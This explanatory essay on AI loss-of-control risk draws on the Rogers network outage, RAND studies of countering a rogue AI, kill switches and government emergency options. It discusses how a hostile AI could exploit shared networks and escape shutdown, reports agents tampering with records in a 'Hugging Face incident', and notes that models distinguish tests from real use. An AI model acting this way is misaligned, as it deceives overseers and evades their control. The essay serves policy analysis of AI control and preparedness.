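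On 8 July 2022 an error during an upgrade brought down the network of Rogers, a large Canadian telecommunications company. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, found that more than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted about 26 hours. Mobile phones, home phones and internet connections failed together because they all used the same core network. Many people could not call 911, and some electronic payments stopped. Global News reported that the outage also affected health care and law enforcement.

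The outage also cut off Rogers's own engineers, who relied on the company's phone and internet service to talk to each other and on its network to reach the broken equipment remotely. Rogers had to send some of them to the equipment in person and give them competitors' SIM cards. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

The events before the outage also show how dependence can reduce caution. Rogers initially rated its seven-stage upgrade as high-risk. Because the early stages went well, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating, and staff no longer had to test the sixth stage in a laboratory or seek higher approval for it. The sixth stage then caused the outage. People could come to trust an AI in the same way, checking it less after each success.

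An outage caused by a hostile AI could be worse, because the fault at Rogers did not change while engineers searched for it and nobody was feeding them false information. The disruption was also limited, since competitors' networks still worked, which is why the SIM cards were useful, and the rest of the world was unaffected.

Uncertainty about who is behind an attack can delay a response even when communications work. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the President during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that mistook an AI's attack for a rival country's might retaliate against the country whose help it needed most.

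### From access to loss of control

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and humans can still switch those chatbots off. An AI can therefore have access to many people without humans losing control of it, and there are several reasons to doubt that such access would lead to a loss of control.

A hostile AI would need working networks as much as people do. An outage on the scale of Rogers's could cut it off from its own copies and from the people it was trying to influence, so a general blackout is an unlikely strategy, at least until the AI has another way to communicate. The AI could still interfere with a few important messages while everything else works normally. Sharing networks also gives it some protection, since people can't deny it the internet without losing the internet themselves.

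Nobody could easily control all communications, because they have many owners. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks and has few if any central points whose failure would bring it all down, according to the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). People can also fall back on radio, printed orders and meetings in person. These are good reasons to think an AI could not silence everyone. But the same redundancy would make it hard for people to cut off an AI that had spread. Fallbacks also don't prevent delays, as the Rogers engineers lost hours even though alternatives existed. They would work best where a response needs only a few people, such as the operators of one data centre and the officials who can order them to act.

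People have another advantage because they own and maintain the chips, electricity and cooling that an AI needs to run. But to shut an AI down, they have to know where it is running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. People must also be willing to bear the loss. If the same data centres ran hospitals' records and banks' payments, cutting their power would do certain and immediate harm to prevent something that might not happen.

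In the extreme case that Vermeer considers, the AI may be able to survive without human maintainers. No present system can do this, since it would take machines that can repair power stations and replace worn-out chips. Until such machines exist, an AI that wrecked society would soon stop working. It would have to get people to keep maintaining it, which they might do because they trusted it, feared it or depended on it.

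Defenders would have AI too. Chan and colleagues think that in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and defences might both speed up and keep pace with each other. Vermeer notes that a government could also give a defensive system whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. But he doubts that a defensive AI could be both strong enough to win and restricted enough to stay under human control. A defensive AI could also share the rogue AI's faults if the two had similar training.

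Some people hope to make society's infrastructure robust enough to withstand a hostile AI. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. The essay points out that defences this good would also work against an obedient superintelligence controlled by a rogue state or a company bent on taking over. That is an advantage over alignment, which does nothing about a bad owner. But nobody can test the defences against an attacker that doesn't exist yet, and they would do little against an AI that people had chosen to trust.

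So access to communications makes loss of control possible without making it likely. Loss of control becomes much more likely if people discover the danger late, or if they depend on the AI so heavily that they can't agree to stop it, and both can happen without the AI seizing a network.

### What governments could do in an emergency

A government would first have to decide that it had an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale of warning levels, in which Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. These levels would be hard to apply, as the Hugging Face incident shows. The agents tampered with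 records and harmed another company, but the incident came from one company's tests and was not widespread in the scale's sense.

The developer can usually act fastest. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI revised its response system, and Axios reports that it aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitoring other AIs. Automatic shutdown is quick, but the monitor could miss a dangerous agent or stop harmless ones. If a company ran 50,000 agents a day and the alarm went off falsely once in 10,000 runs, it would shut down five harmless agents a day (own arithmetic). That would matter little to a research company but more to a hospital, and staff might be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive.

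If an AI had already spread, governments would have much worse options. Vermeer examined three options that the United States might be able to use worldwide, alone and at short notice. The table compares them with cutting the power locally, which he left out of his main analysis because it lacks global reach.

| Option | Possible benefit | Cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to a data centre or region | Stops the copies running there | Everyone who uses that power or those computers loses service | Copies may be running elsewhere |
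| Shut down the internet | Makes it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate | Severe harm to finance, public safety, industry and military operations | The AI may find other routes, and its copies survive |
| Set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics | Might disable computers and power supplies over wide areas | Massive damage to infrastructure that people need, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield computers, and covering a tenth of the world's land might take 150 detonations |
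| Release a defensive AI | Could delete the rogue AI's copies or take up the computing power they need | Less physical damage, but a risk of losing control of the defensive AI as well | The idea is still highly speculative |

An internet shutdown would also force people to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet. Other countries could mistake nuclear detonations for the start of a war, so a government that hadn't warned them might cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent. Vermeer considers defensive AI more likely to work than the other two global options, but concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He thinks local measures would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets, and he wants governments to agree on plans with their partners before a crisis.

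Local measures are easiest and most effective before an AI has spread, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments may commit to measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report also notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good test results are now a weaker reason to wait.

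Governments can ease this dilemma by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response and by lowering the downsides of acting early. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, clear rules for when to raise the alarm, regular exercises and protection for whistleblowers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, but according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it concludes that society will need layered safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions. The report also calls for stronger critical infrastructure, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

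Some of this work is ordinary. After its outage, Rogers gave its emergency staff backup connections from other companies and built a separate network for managing its equipment. Xona Partners advised it to hold broader emergency drills and to tell customers how to reach emergency services when its network is down. Governments could require similar backups for the people who would have to shut down an AI system, and could check that hospitals and banks can run for a few days without that system. A shutdown order would then do less harm, so officials would have less reason to delay one while waiting for better evidence.
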